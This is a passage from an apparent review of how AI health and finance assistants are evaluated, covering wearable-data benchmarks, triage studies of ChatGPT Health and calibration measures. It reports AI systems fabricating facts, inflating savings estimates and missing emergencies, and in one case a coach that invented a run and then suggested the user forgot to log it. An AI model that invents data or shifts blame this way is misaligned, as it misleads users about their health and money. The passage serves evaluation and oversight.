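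An earlier version of the benchmark let models exploit this habit, because a few predictable pairs were so often the right answer that models could do well without seeing the data. The researchers revised the questions, but some of the problem may remain. Without any wearable data, Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 17.3% overall but got 42.6% on questions that depend on a user's longer history, such as spotting anomalies against a baseline. It must have guessed many of those answers from the other information or from the options.

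### Invented people with planted faults

The newest models do much better on simple questions about invented people. For *AskWearables*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) generated 45 days of data for ten people and added a fault or an unusual pattern to the data for nine of them. In late November, they asked nine models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, ten questions about each person. The answer key came from each person's simulated behavior, which the generator recorded separately from the device readings.

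The researchers tested each model in three setups. With *raw data*, the model received the whole export in its prompt. With *open tools*, it could fetch any measure for any dates but had to do the calculations itself. With *fixed code*, a second language model turned the question into a structured query, previously tested software computed the answer, and the assistant received the result with warnings about problems such as missing days. The fixed-code system is AskWearables, so the researchers were testing their own product with their own questions and scoring rules.

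Across all nine models, accuracy was 83% with raw data, 82% with open tools and 97% with fixed code. Most of the gain went to weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, rose from 63% to 98%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98%, 98% and 100% in the three setups, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 96%, 99% and 100%. Gemini 4 Neon improved from 82% to 98%, but most of its raw-data failures were runs that reached the output length limit before giving an answer. Excluding such runs, and a trend question whose scoring matched the product's own rule, reduces the average advantage of fixed code over raw data from 14 points to 7.

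The next table gives accuracy by fault, in per cent, averaged over the models.

| Person's data | Raw data | Open tools | Fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 84 | 82 | 99 |
| Phone and watch both count steps | 80 | 68 | 97 |
| Travel across time zones | 83 | 81 | 96 |
| Daylight-saving change | 84 | 84 | 96 |
| Five missing days | 74 | 78 | 96 |
| Last three days not synced | 73 | 80 | 96 |
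| New watch from another maker | 83 | 80 | 99 |
| Three short nights | 79 | 81 | 99 |
| Heart-rate variability rising | 96 | 90 | 98 |
| Heart-rate variability falling | 89 | 91 | 94 |

Missing and unsynced days lowered accuracy most with raw data, while duplicate steps lowered it most with open tools. Time changes had little effect, perhaps because every question included explicit dates. The new watch also had little effect, but Kodathala and colleagues describe no difference between the two watches' readings, so this fault may be milder than the jumps Fowler saw when he changed watches.

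The duplicate steps produced a clear systematic error. One person walked 7,409 steps in a day, but OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reported 11,405, both with raw data and with open tools, because it added the phone's count to the watch's. The generator had the phone repeat 90% of the watch's steps for nine of the 15 waking hours. If the steps are spread evenly, counting them twice adds 0.9 × 9/15 = 54%, which matches the model's error. Comparing the two answers would not have revealed the error, because they were identical.

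The models scored lowest on a question about the trend in heart-rate variability over four weeks. Eight of the ten people had no trend, and an overseer needs records like theirs to catch a model that explains noise. With raw data, the models answered this question correctly in 44% of runs, or about 40 of 90. Even if all 40 correct answers were for people without a trend, the models would still have failed on 32 of those people's 72 runs. Some of these runs may have ended without an answer, but in others the model reported noise as a trend. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, compared weekly averages and reported a decline where there was none. The fixed code got every trend right, partly because it reports a trend only when the slope is clearly different from zero.

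### Refusing and repeating

Five of the 100 questions had no supportable answer, such as a weekly step total with three days missing. The correct response to these was *abstention*, or declining to answer. The models abstained in 31 of 45 runs with raw data, 35 with open tools and 41 with fixed code. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon abstained every time in every setup. Needless refusals were rare, at 2, 9 and 11 of 756 runs in the three setups, respectively.

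A warning about missing data didn't always prevent an error. Llama 3.3 70B received a total of 29,680 steps with a note that it covered only four of seven days and that the true total was unknown, but it still reported 29,680. With fixed code, most of the remaining errors occurred after the software had returned a result, so better calculation alone wouldn't remove them.

Real records were harder. Kodathala and colleagues repeated the comparison on Fitbit data from 16 people, using only the six open-weight models (those whose trained parameters are public). On eight questions that the data couldn't answer, the models declined to answer in 12 of 48 runs with raw data and only 3 of 48 with fixed code. Fixed code raised accuracy for four of the models but lowered it for both OpenAI models, from about 90% to about 80%. A later version recovered most of that loss, but the researchers had seen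 the earlier results on these questions before they revised it.

They also tested repeatability by asking the open-weight models 20 questions about sleep five times each. The models gave identical answers on 49% of the questions with raw data, 49% with open tools and 86% with fixed code. They were right all five times on 70%, 60% and 88%, respectively. However, with open tools, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answer every time on 12 questions but was always right on only 7, so it repeated the same wrong answer all five times on at least 5 questions.

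### A faulty answer key

The advantage of fixed code disappeared on questions written by other researchers. PHIA, the Personal Health Insights Agent, is a Google research system that answers questions about wearable data by writing and running code. Its developers released 4,000 questions about four synthetic users, with calculated answers. On a sample of these questions that AskWearables was meant to handle, the nine models averaged 56% with raw data, 55% with open tools and 50% with fixed code. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% with raw data but 45% with fixed code, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67% and 52%.

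The product's privacy rules caused many of these errors by limiting the data released to a minimum. A user who asked how many nights fell below a threshold got a yes or no instead of a number. After Kodathala and colleagues changed these rules and revised the query instructions, fixed code and raw data each scored 55% on new questions. This test again used only the open-weight models.

On PHIA questions outside AskWearables' range, models declined to answer in 84% of runs with AskWearables, compared with 48% with raw data. The higher rate overstates their judgment, because a model could have calculated the answers to 26 of those 60 questions from the data, and the scoring counted any calculation as wrong. However, models with raw data matched PHIA's key on those 26 questions in only 54 of 234 runs.

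PHIA's answer key also contains errors: its answers for "the last 7 days" cover eight days, and its "sleep minutes" measure time in bed. The extra day makes a weekly total about 14% too high but barely changes an average. Tested software that followed the questions as written matched 78% of the PHIA answers it could be compared with, and 95% when it used PHIA's date ranges. The 56%, 55% and 50% figures above are corrected for the date ranges, but not for every mismatch between a question and its answer. Errors like these can systematically lower a correct model's score on a known-answer test.

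### Finding all the evidence

*LifeAgentBench* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the relevant entries in a large database, a step the other benchmarks mostly skip. It contains 22,573 questions about the diet, sleep, activity and emotions of 100 people. Of the 13 models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, scoring 58.9% with the data in its prompt and 55.7% when it had to write its own database queries.

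Those queries often returned incomplete evidence without an error. DeepSeek's queries ran without an error 89% of the time, but only 56% of those that ran returned all the evidence the question needed. So on about 39% of all questions, the model got a result that looked normal but was incomplete. When it had all the evidence, it answered correctly 91% of the time. Tian and colleagues had cleaned the records first, so their test didn't measure how the models handle missing or unreliable data.

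*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Personal Health Agent, which combines three agents built on Gemini 2.0. One analyzes data, one supplies medical knowledge and one coaches the user. The evaluation covered ten tasks, used more than 7,000 human annotations and included tests of the code that the data agent wrote. But for the complete system, the researchers relied on ratings by users and health coaches rather than known answers. Google presents the agent as research, not as a product.

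### Laboratory reports

There is less evidence on laboratory reports. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that only 5.2% of the questions in existing health benchmarks included laboratory results, while 17.7% included wearable data and 0.6% included text copied from medical records. Many health benchmarks test medical knowledge or triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care), neither of which requires reading a record.

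*Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* is the best recent test on real reports. It found that diagnoses were less accurate when the models weren't told what the doctor suspected. Accuracy was 93% at best, but the cases were clear ones, since the researchers screened 449 patients, kept only the 220 whose blood counts showed a characteristic pattern, and sampled 100 of those. They also gave the models the laboratory's reference ranges, so the study can't show whether a model would apply the wrong range from memory.

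The errors differed by model and task. GPT-5 had the most accurate diagnoses but made up facts 12 times when explaining the blood analyzer's printed warnings. DeepSeek R1 made up a fact once, in a different task, and Grok 4 never did. Grok 4 made nine reasoning errors when recommending next steps, because its recommendations were generic and didn't fit the patient. These clusters suggest that each model has its own repeatable weakness, though the counts don't show whether GPT-5's 12 made-up facts had anything else in common.

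*WearableQA* includes blood markers, but Lee and colleagues don't report a separate score for them. An older study, *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (2025), tested OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.2 with 99 questions about how factors such as smoking or medication affect laboratory tests. The questions come from general medical knowledge, so they test a different skill from reading one person's report.

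### Household finance

OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports results from the company's own benchmark of difficult personal finance tasks. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the feature's default model at launch, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. More than 50 finance professionals helped with the evaluation. The score combines the quality of a response with its accuracy, and OpenAI doesn't report the two separately, so a 79 could reflect either frequent calculation mistakes or mediocre advice.

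The launch page also contains a sample conversation that a reader can check. A user asks for a plan to save a little more, and ChatGPT lists the user's spending from February 1 to May 9 (98 days, or 3.2 months), proposes monthly caps, and estimates the savings. The table compares ChatGPT's estimates with what the caps would save relative to the user's average monthly spending.

| Category | Spending in 98 days | Monthly average | Proposed monthly cap | Saving from the cap | Saving in the plan |
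|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining and drinks | $1,620 | $503 | $450 | $53 | $200 |
| Shopping | $1,250 | $388 | $300 | $88 | $200 |
| Transportation | $1,450 | $450 | $400 | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries and household | $2,150 | $667 | $543 to $652 | $15 to $124 | $125 |

The grocery cap is based on a weekly target of $125 to $150. The plan's estimated savings total about $705 a month, including $30 from cancelled subscriptions. Every estimate is too high, and the caps would save between about $235 and $345. The plan also includes an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings, which is at least $155 more than the caps would free up.

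This is one promotional example, perhaps simplified for display, and it can't show how often ChatGPT makes such mistakes. But it has all the features of a confident systematic error. The plan is specific and plausible, its mistakes are all in the same direction, and the figures that contradict it are in the same answer, though a reader would have to divide each total by 3.2 to notice.

Other finance benchmarks only partly fill the gap. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 60% on FinanceAgent, but that benchmark covers tasks such as analyzing company earnings reports. *MortarBench* (2026) is closer to a household's records. Its questions come from loan officers' work, and each concerns 60 days of bank transactions, sometimes with a loan application. The answer is yes or no, or a list of transactions or accounts, so a grader can identify exactly which payment a model wrongly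 included or left out.

Synthetic records could extend such tests without exposing anyone's bank account. *PersonaLedger* (2026) describes 30 million artificial transactions for 23,000 invented users. A language model proposes transactions that suit each person's circumstances, and a separate program enforces rules, such as requiring income to cover spending over a reasonable period. A tester could add card payments, transfers and refunds to records like these and know the true total.

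### Direction and doubt

None of these headline scores shows whether the wrong answers were too high or too low. The duplicate steps in *AskWearables* raised a total by 54%, while a weekly total that ignores three missing days is about 43% too low. If one user has the first fault and another has the second, their errors nearly cancel when averaged, even though each error would recur for every user with the same fault.

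In *BALMS*, Wu, Pillai and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict people's own ratings of their mood, stress and anxiety from phone and wearable data. They measured the average size of the errors, ignoring whether predictions were too high or too low. A model that rates half its users one point too anxious therefore scores 0.5, the same as an unbiased model that rates a quarter of them one point too high and a quarter one point too low. For anxiety, the best combination of model and method had an error of 0.81, slightly worse than the 0.80 of a baseline that predicts the average.

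Lee and colleagues measured one kind of directional bias, a preference for particular answer letters. They spread the correct answers evenly over the letters A to J, so any strong preference for a letter had to be a bias. When the models answered without reasoning first, Llama 3.2 3B chose a single letter 51.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose its most frequent letter 14.5% of the time. Claude's figure fell to 10.6% when it reasoned step by step. Lee and colleagues didn't report a similar breakdown for the content of the answers, such as how often a model called a strong relationship weak.

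The scores don't measure a model's confidence either. *WearableQA* counts a blank answer as wrong, which rewards guessing. *AskWearables* accepts "unknown", but neither test asks for a confidence rating. GPT-5.4's 26 wrong answers on user-specific pairs may have been guesses that it would have rated at 10%, or they may all have been confident claims that the two signals were unrelated.

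## What have tests of consumer health assistants found?

Unlike most benchmarks, triage tests record the direction of an assistant's errors. An assistant *under-triages* when it recommends less urgent care than a case needs, which can be fatal, and *over-triages* when it recommends more, which mostly wastes time and money.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health from January 9 to 11, days after its launch. They wrote 30 medical scenarios and made two versions of each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory values and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor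 insurance, and whether the patient passed on someone else's opinion, such as a friend's remark that it was nothing serious.

Three physicians set the correct urgency of each vignette on a four-level scale. They accepted two neighbouring levels for half of the vignettes and only one level for the other half. The table shows the 480 responses to vignettes with one correct level.

| Correct advice | Scenarios | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
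|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 45 | not possible | 83 |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 119 | 8 | 1 |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 123 | 2 | 35 |
| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 31 | 33 | not possible |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 52% of its responses to emergencies and over-triaged in 65% of its responses to non-urgent cases, though it never sent a non-urgent patient to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret these figures as a *central-tendency bias*, a pull towards the middle of the scale. Like a fitness algorithm that starts from the population average, an assistant that starts from a typical case and adjusts too little for the details will tell very sick people to wait and healthy people to see a doctor.

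ChatGPT Health was too urgent in 119 of the 480 responses and not urgent enough in 43, so an overseer who looked only at the average would conclude it was slightly overcautious.

However, the evidence for a general pull towards the middle of the scale is mixed. Errors on emergencies and non-urgent cases, at the two ends, can only go towards the middle, so their direction is not evidence of a pull. The high error rates there are consistent with one. But at the two middle levels, 43 of the 46 errors went towards the nearer end of the scale.

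The errors also cluster by condition, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. ChatGPT Health over-triaged a young adult with rectal bleeding, probably from haemorrhoids, in 31 of 32 responses. It over-triaged Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that can resemble a stroke, in 22 of 32, and under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32. The study included only four non-urgent scenarios and two emergencies, too few to tell whether ChatGPT Health tends to choose middle levels of urgency or makes mistakes about a few particular conditions. Both kinds of error would be systematic, but an overseer would look for them in different ways.

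The 52% comes from two diagnoses. The asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 misses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin, for the other five. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would give an under-triage rate of 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither figure estimates how many real emergencies the product would miss, because the scenarios are not a representative sample of such emergencies.

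The study provides much stronger evidence of a repeated error in the asthma case. ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned the patient's slightly high carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but then offered reassurance because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Changing the patient's race, sex or circumstances seldom altered the advice.

### Reassuring results and reassuring friends

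For an assistant that reads personal records, the effect of adding test results matters more than the headline rate. In non-urgent cases, adding them cut over-triage from 61 of 64 responses to 22 of 64, as normal results should. In emergencies, under-triage went from 15 of 32 to 18 of 32, a difference that could be due to chance. But all the added misses were in ketoacidosis, where under-triage rose from 0 to 5 of 16. In several of those responses, ChatGPT Health identified the condition and then called the patient's normal potassium and creatinine levels reassuring.

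Normal results also seemed to interfere with a safeguard. ChatGPT Health can show a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. For one patient at high risk, the banner appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal ones, although blood tests have no bearing on suicide risk. For another patient, adding normal results raised the count from 7 to 16. Ten of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts never triggered the banner. The safeguard was unreliable, but the study doesn't show how it is generally affected by normal results, which would be common in a connected medical record.

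A friend's opinion has a weaker effect than the published summary suggests. In vignettes with two acceptable levels, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without a remark from someone else and in 32 of 240 with one. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The paper's odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between vignettes.

The abstract attributes this to family or friends minimizing symptoms, but the remarks could be falsely alarming as well as falsely reassuring. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In vignettes with one correct level, remarks had no significant effect on under-triage. So other people's opinions do affect ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases, but there is little evidence that they mainly make it less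 urgent.

### The dispute over format

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and misrepresents ChatGPT's real-world performance. OpenAI also told Medical Economics that the product was meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that the company was still improving it before a wider release.

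The study's prompt did rule out such a conversation, with instructions to use only the information in the message, choose one of four letters, and answer even if ChatGPT Health would normally ask clarifying questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that these instructions exclude hedged advice. They argued that an assistant that misses emergencies when given clean clinical information is unlikely to do better with what real patients type.

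Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Their March version reported one experiment with five general-purpose models and 17 scenarios of their own. The models scored 6.4 points higher on messages written the way patients write than on the exam-style prompt. On the asthma scenario, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 answers when it replied in its own words, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 25 answers in its own words and in none by letter. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

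A second experiment, added in a later version, used the 60 original vignettes and changed one element at a time. Six models answered each vignette in four formats. The patient was always a white man who reported no outside opinion and no obstacle to care. Two language models converted the free-text answers to the four-level scale.

| Patient's message | Form of answer | Within accepted range, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
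|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, free text combined with a patient's wording did slightly worse than the original prompt. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim that natural conversation improves triage but kept the narrower claim that the format changes the score. The last column covers the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes that produced the 52% figure. On these vignettes, the same six models had rates from 17% to 50%.

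All the free-text misses were one level too low, at "within 24–48 hours". Many of those answers recommended same-day care, and a trip to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or the patient couldn't take one. The scale has no level for same-day care, and the judging models had instructions to ignore conditional advice and score only the main recommendation. A physician who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe and disagreed that the asthma case required an emergency department. Part of the measured error may therefore reflect disagreement between doctors.

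The replication is good evidence that the under-triage rate from these vignettes depends heavily on the format. It can't separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring, because it collected a new response for each format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also couldn't test ChatGPT Health, because it wasn't available in Australia. The closest comparison is the original study's data for the same version of the patient, in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes.

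Format doesn't explain everything, though. With the original prompt, the six models sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency department in all 12 runs. With the same prompt, ChatGPT Health failed to do so in 13 of 16, including the version that the replication used. This suggests a weakness in the product or in GPT-5 mini, the model behind it at the time, although the evidence comes from only one vignette.

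Ramaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the replication. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release from their hospital system, says that the study assessed a single point in time and that the team plans to test updated versions.

### Later models and vague complaints

Later tests of general-purpose models found fewer misses, but they used different cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 7 of 150 respiratory cases, compared with 14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 20 for Grok 4.1. Among the 50 high-risk cases, the counts were 4, 8 and 11. ChatGPT over-triaged 8 cases, about as many as it under-triaged, whereas Grok under-triaged nearly twice as many as it over-triaged. A much smaller test, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence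 for Patient Self-Triage*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini recommended the emergency department for all five emergency vignettes, while the British health service's online symptom checker missed one. The five included stroke and sepsis, so the result is consistent with ChatGPT Health's perfect record on textbook emergencies but is weak evidence of how well the assistants handle less obvious ones.

OpenAI's defence of its product depends on the assistant asking for the facts it lacks. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports a July test of this with models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Four scripted patients each opened with a vague message and revealed more in later turns. In 9 of 12 first replies, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

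In a demonstration by Hua and colleagues, one patient reported vomiting and suspected food poisoning, but later mentioned diabetes and a skipped insulin dose. None of the three models' first replies asked about chronic illness or regular medication. A short instruction to ask questions before giving advice reduced the number of replies with early advice from 9 of 12 to none, but still only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. The demonstration used one run per case, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a conversation doesn't automatically supply the missing fact. An assistant connected to the patient's medical record might have found the diabetes without asking, if it had checked the record.

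### When people use the assistant

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on the public's use of chatbots for medical decisions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios. For each one, they chose one of five levels of care, from staying home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice.

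When the researchers gave the full scenarios to the models alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that these participants had, and chose the right level of care about as often. All four groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

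Information got lost in two places. During conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their score when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Participants also often left relevant conditions out of their answers even when the model had mentioned them.

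The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. If they had picked at random from the models' suggestions, about 34% would have been correct, so they could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

The trial was large, randomized and preregistered (the researchers published their plan in advance), so it is strong evidence that these three models didn't help people with these tasks. The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably overstates the loss from human involvement, because a single correct condition earned a full score, which favors longer lists. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms, and someone in real pain might read more or less carefully.

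The main reason for caution in applying the result today is the age of the models. Bean and colleagues collected the data from August to October 2024, and GPT-4o, the best of the three at choosing care, got less than half as many wearable-data questions right as Gemini 3.1 Pro in *WearableQA*. OpenAI told OPB, for *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns. Newer models may ask better questions, and connected records can supply facts that users forget, but users may still not recognize the right suggestion. Replacing the participants with simulated users wouldn't settle whether the result still applies. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results in each scenario were unrelated to those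 of real people.

Kenny Lin, a family physician, discusses both *Nature Medicine* studies in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* and concludes that chatbots need to get much better at asking for information that patients don't know is relevant. Better questions would address the first loss but not the second.

### Invented workouts in Google Health

Google Health replaced the Fitbit app in 2026 and includes a paid AI coach built on Gemini. According to Android Authority, the coach's first report to Will Sattelberg, a reviewer for the technology site 9to5Google, correctly described the previous night's sleep and a recent workout but also described a 5-mile run that had never happened. In Sattelberg's account of the correction, quoted by OSnews, the coach replied that it had made up the run, then asked whether he might have forgotten to log one. The run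 stayed on the app's home screen even though his account held no record of it.

In August, TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* quoted a Reddit user whose workout summary included an analysis of exercise form, which the user's Fitbit Inspire can't measure. In September, TechRadar's *‘This is a neverending fight’* reported complaints that the app logged inaccurate food data, which one user called "almost dangerous".

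A single well-documented case can prove that a fault is possible. Sattelberg's case is especially useful because it includes what happened after he corrected the coach. It suggests that the chat and the home screen drew on different stored information, so admitting the error in one didn't correct the other. A tester could turn the case into a known-answer test by giving the coach a day with no run, checking its summary, correcting any error, and checking again.

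Complaints can't show how common a fault is, because users decide whether to post and the share who do is unknown. Suppose 200 users complain about invented workouts. If one in ten affected users posts, the fault affected 2,000 people, but if only one in 10,000 does, it affected two million. News coverage can also encourage others to post, so complaints can rise even when errors don't.

Users are also more likely to complain about errors they can recognize. Most people would notice if their watch missed a five-mile run yesterday, but hardly anyone would notice if it recorded 25 minutes too little deep sleep. A product with many obvious errors can therefore attract more complaints than one with a consistent bias that nobody notices. If complaints fall after an update, the remaining errors may just be harder to see.

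Google says it developed the coach with a panel of medical experts and its own clinical and sports scientists. An August update let users hide the coach, according to TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach*. Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*, found the app much improved that month but thought its AI remembered too much. Stinson (2026), in *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike*, reports that in October Google released a patch for problems with the coach's memory, customization, communication and link to Apple Health, and promised further upgrades. Some users were still dissatisfied at the end of November. Better memory might prevent some invented workouts, but only a before-and-after test on known records could show whether the patch did.

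### How far users trust the answers

Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot for health information at least once a month. Mount Sinai says about 40 million people use ChatGPT Health every day, but the product was open to only a limited group at the time, so the number presumably refers to ChatGPT as a whole. Neither figure measures how many people believe the answers or act on them.

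Ramaswamy and colleagues assert that patients act on a chatbot's medical advice regardless of its quality, citing an experiment by Shekar and colleagues, *People overtrust AI-generated medical advice despite low accuracy* (2025). The British trial suggests that overtrust is only part of the problem. Its participants often accepted wrong suggestions but also often ignored correct ones, so their trust bore little relation to whether the model was right. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back information to test the model's suggestions against it later, a sensible check that few people are likely to think of.

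Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that users can learn when to trust an assistant only if its failures follow a pattern they can see. Their example is the crisis banner, which appeared for some patients at lower risk but not for others at higher risk. The argument applies equally to a bias that users never notice.

There is even less evidence about trust in the wearable readings themselves. Bean and colleagues gave their participants no wearable data, and the Google Health complaints are mostly about the coach. The Fitbit Inspire owner rejected the form analysis because they knew the band can't measure form, but someone who knows that may still accept the numbers it does produce without question.

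## Does an assistant's stated confidence track its errors?

Following a chatbot because it "seemed pretty confident", as one participant in the British trial did, is sensible if assistants are less confident when they are wrong. Testing this requires measuring confidence, and there are several ways to do so, which don't always give the same result.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest method is to ask the assistant how sure it is, as a percentage or in words. The assistant generates its reply the same way it generates any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training text teaches a model how people express confidence, not how often those people are right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than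 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Token probabilities are another source of confidence estimates. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Averaging the probabilities of the tokens in an answer shows how strongly the model favoured that text over alternatives. But a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, has usually reached its answer before it writes the final line, so the tokens in that line get probabilities close to 1. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that the signal can even reverse. In one open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, a higher answer probability predicted right answers with reasoning switched off but wrong answers with it switched on. An overseer therefore has to test the signal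 again after changing settings. Outside testers often can't use it, because companies generally don't release these probabilities for their best reasoning models.

A model's internal activations are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Researchers with access to them can train a *probe*, a small classifier that uses them to predict whether the answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes find a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but that it is almost unrelated to the signal behind the model's stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the overconfidence to a few internal components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting only the ten most important components improved calibration considerably. So a model may contain useful information about its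 likely errors that never reaches the user. Training a probe to extract that information requires many answers already marked right or wrong.

Agreement between repeated answers can also serve as a measure of confidence, although a biased assistant will agree with itself.

### Calibration and ranking

The most common measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

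ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose an assistant gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 40 answers at 60% and gets 24 right. The first bin is off by 15 points and the second is exact, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

The *Brier score* works on single answers. If q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

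Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (q − a)²

and lower is better. A wrong answer at 90% confidence costs 0.81, while a wrong answer at 60% costs 0.36. An assistant gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right, so exaggeration doesn't pay.

Neither formula directly measures whether an assistant is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers measure this with the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. An assistant can have a perfect score of 1 and still be badly overconfident, for example if it states 99% confidence when right and 98% when wrong, but half its answers are wrong.

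A user with one answer needs the stated percentage to be accurate, but an overseer who can check only 50 answers out of 1,000 can use any figure that ranks the doubtful ones lowest. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) shows that a model's raw figure may help little even with ranking. The model's draft reports had an average quality score of 0.447 both when it stated a confidence of 8 or more and when it stated 10. After the researchers trained it on cases with known answers, the scores were 0.560 and 0.642 respectively. However, the trained model gave a 10 to only 53 reports, compared with 1,379 before.

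### How good calibration can hide a bias

Suppose an assistant tells 1,000 users whether their fitness has changed, and states 90% confidence every time. 900 of them have worn the same device throughout, and the assistant is right about 850 of these. The other 100 recently switched devices, and it is right about only 50, because it mistakes the difference between devices for a change in fitness. All 1,000 answers fall into one confidence bin, where accuracy is also 90%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero even though the assistant misled half of the users who switched devices.

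An assistant that accounted for the switch could give the same answers but state 94.4% confidence to the first group and 50% to the second. The table compares the two.

| Measure | 90% for everyone | 94.4% or 50%, by group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.072 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The ECE doesn't distinguish the assistants, but the Brier score and the AUROC do. An overseer who saw only the first column would have no reason to suspect that device switches were the problem. Any assistant that was right 90% of the time and always stated 90% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.090.

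Maximin Lange's team saw models give recommendations for patients in unfamiliar contexts with the same numerical confidence as for textbook cases. Lange, a researcher at King's College London, described this to Managed Healthcare Executive in *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026).

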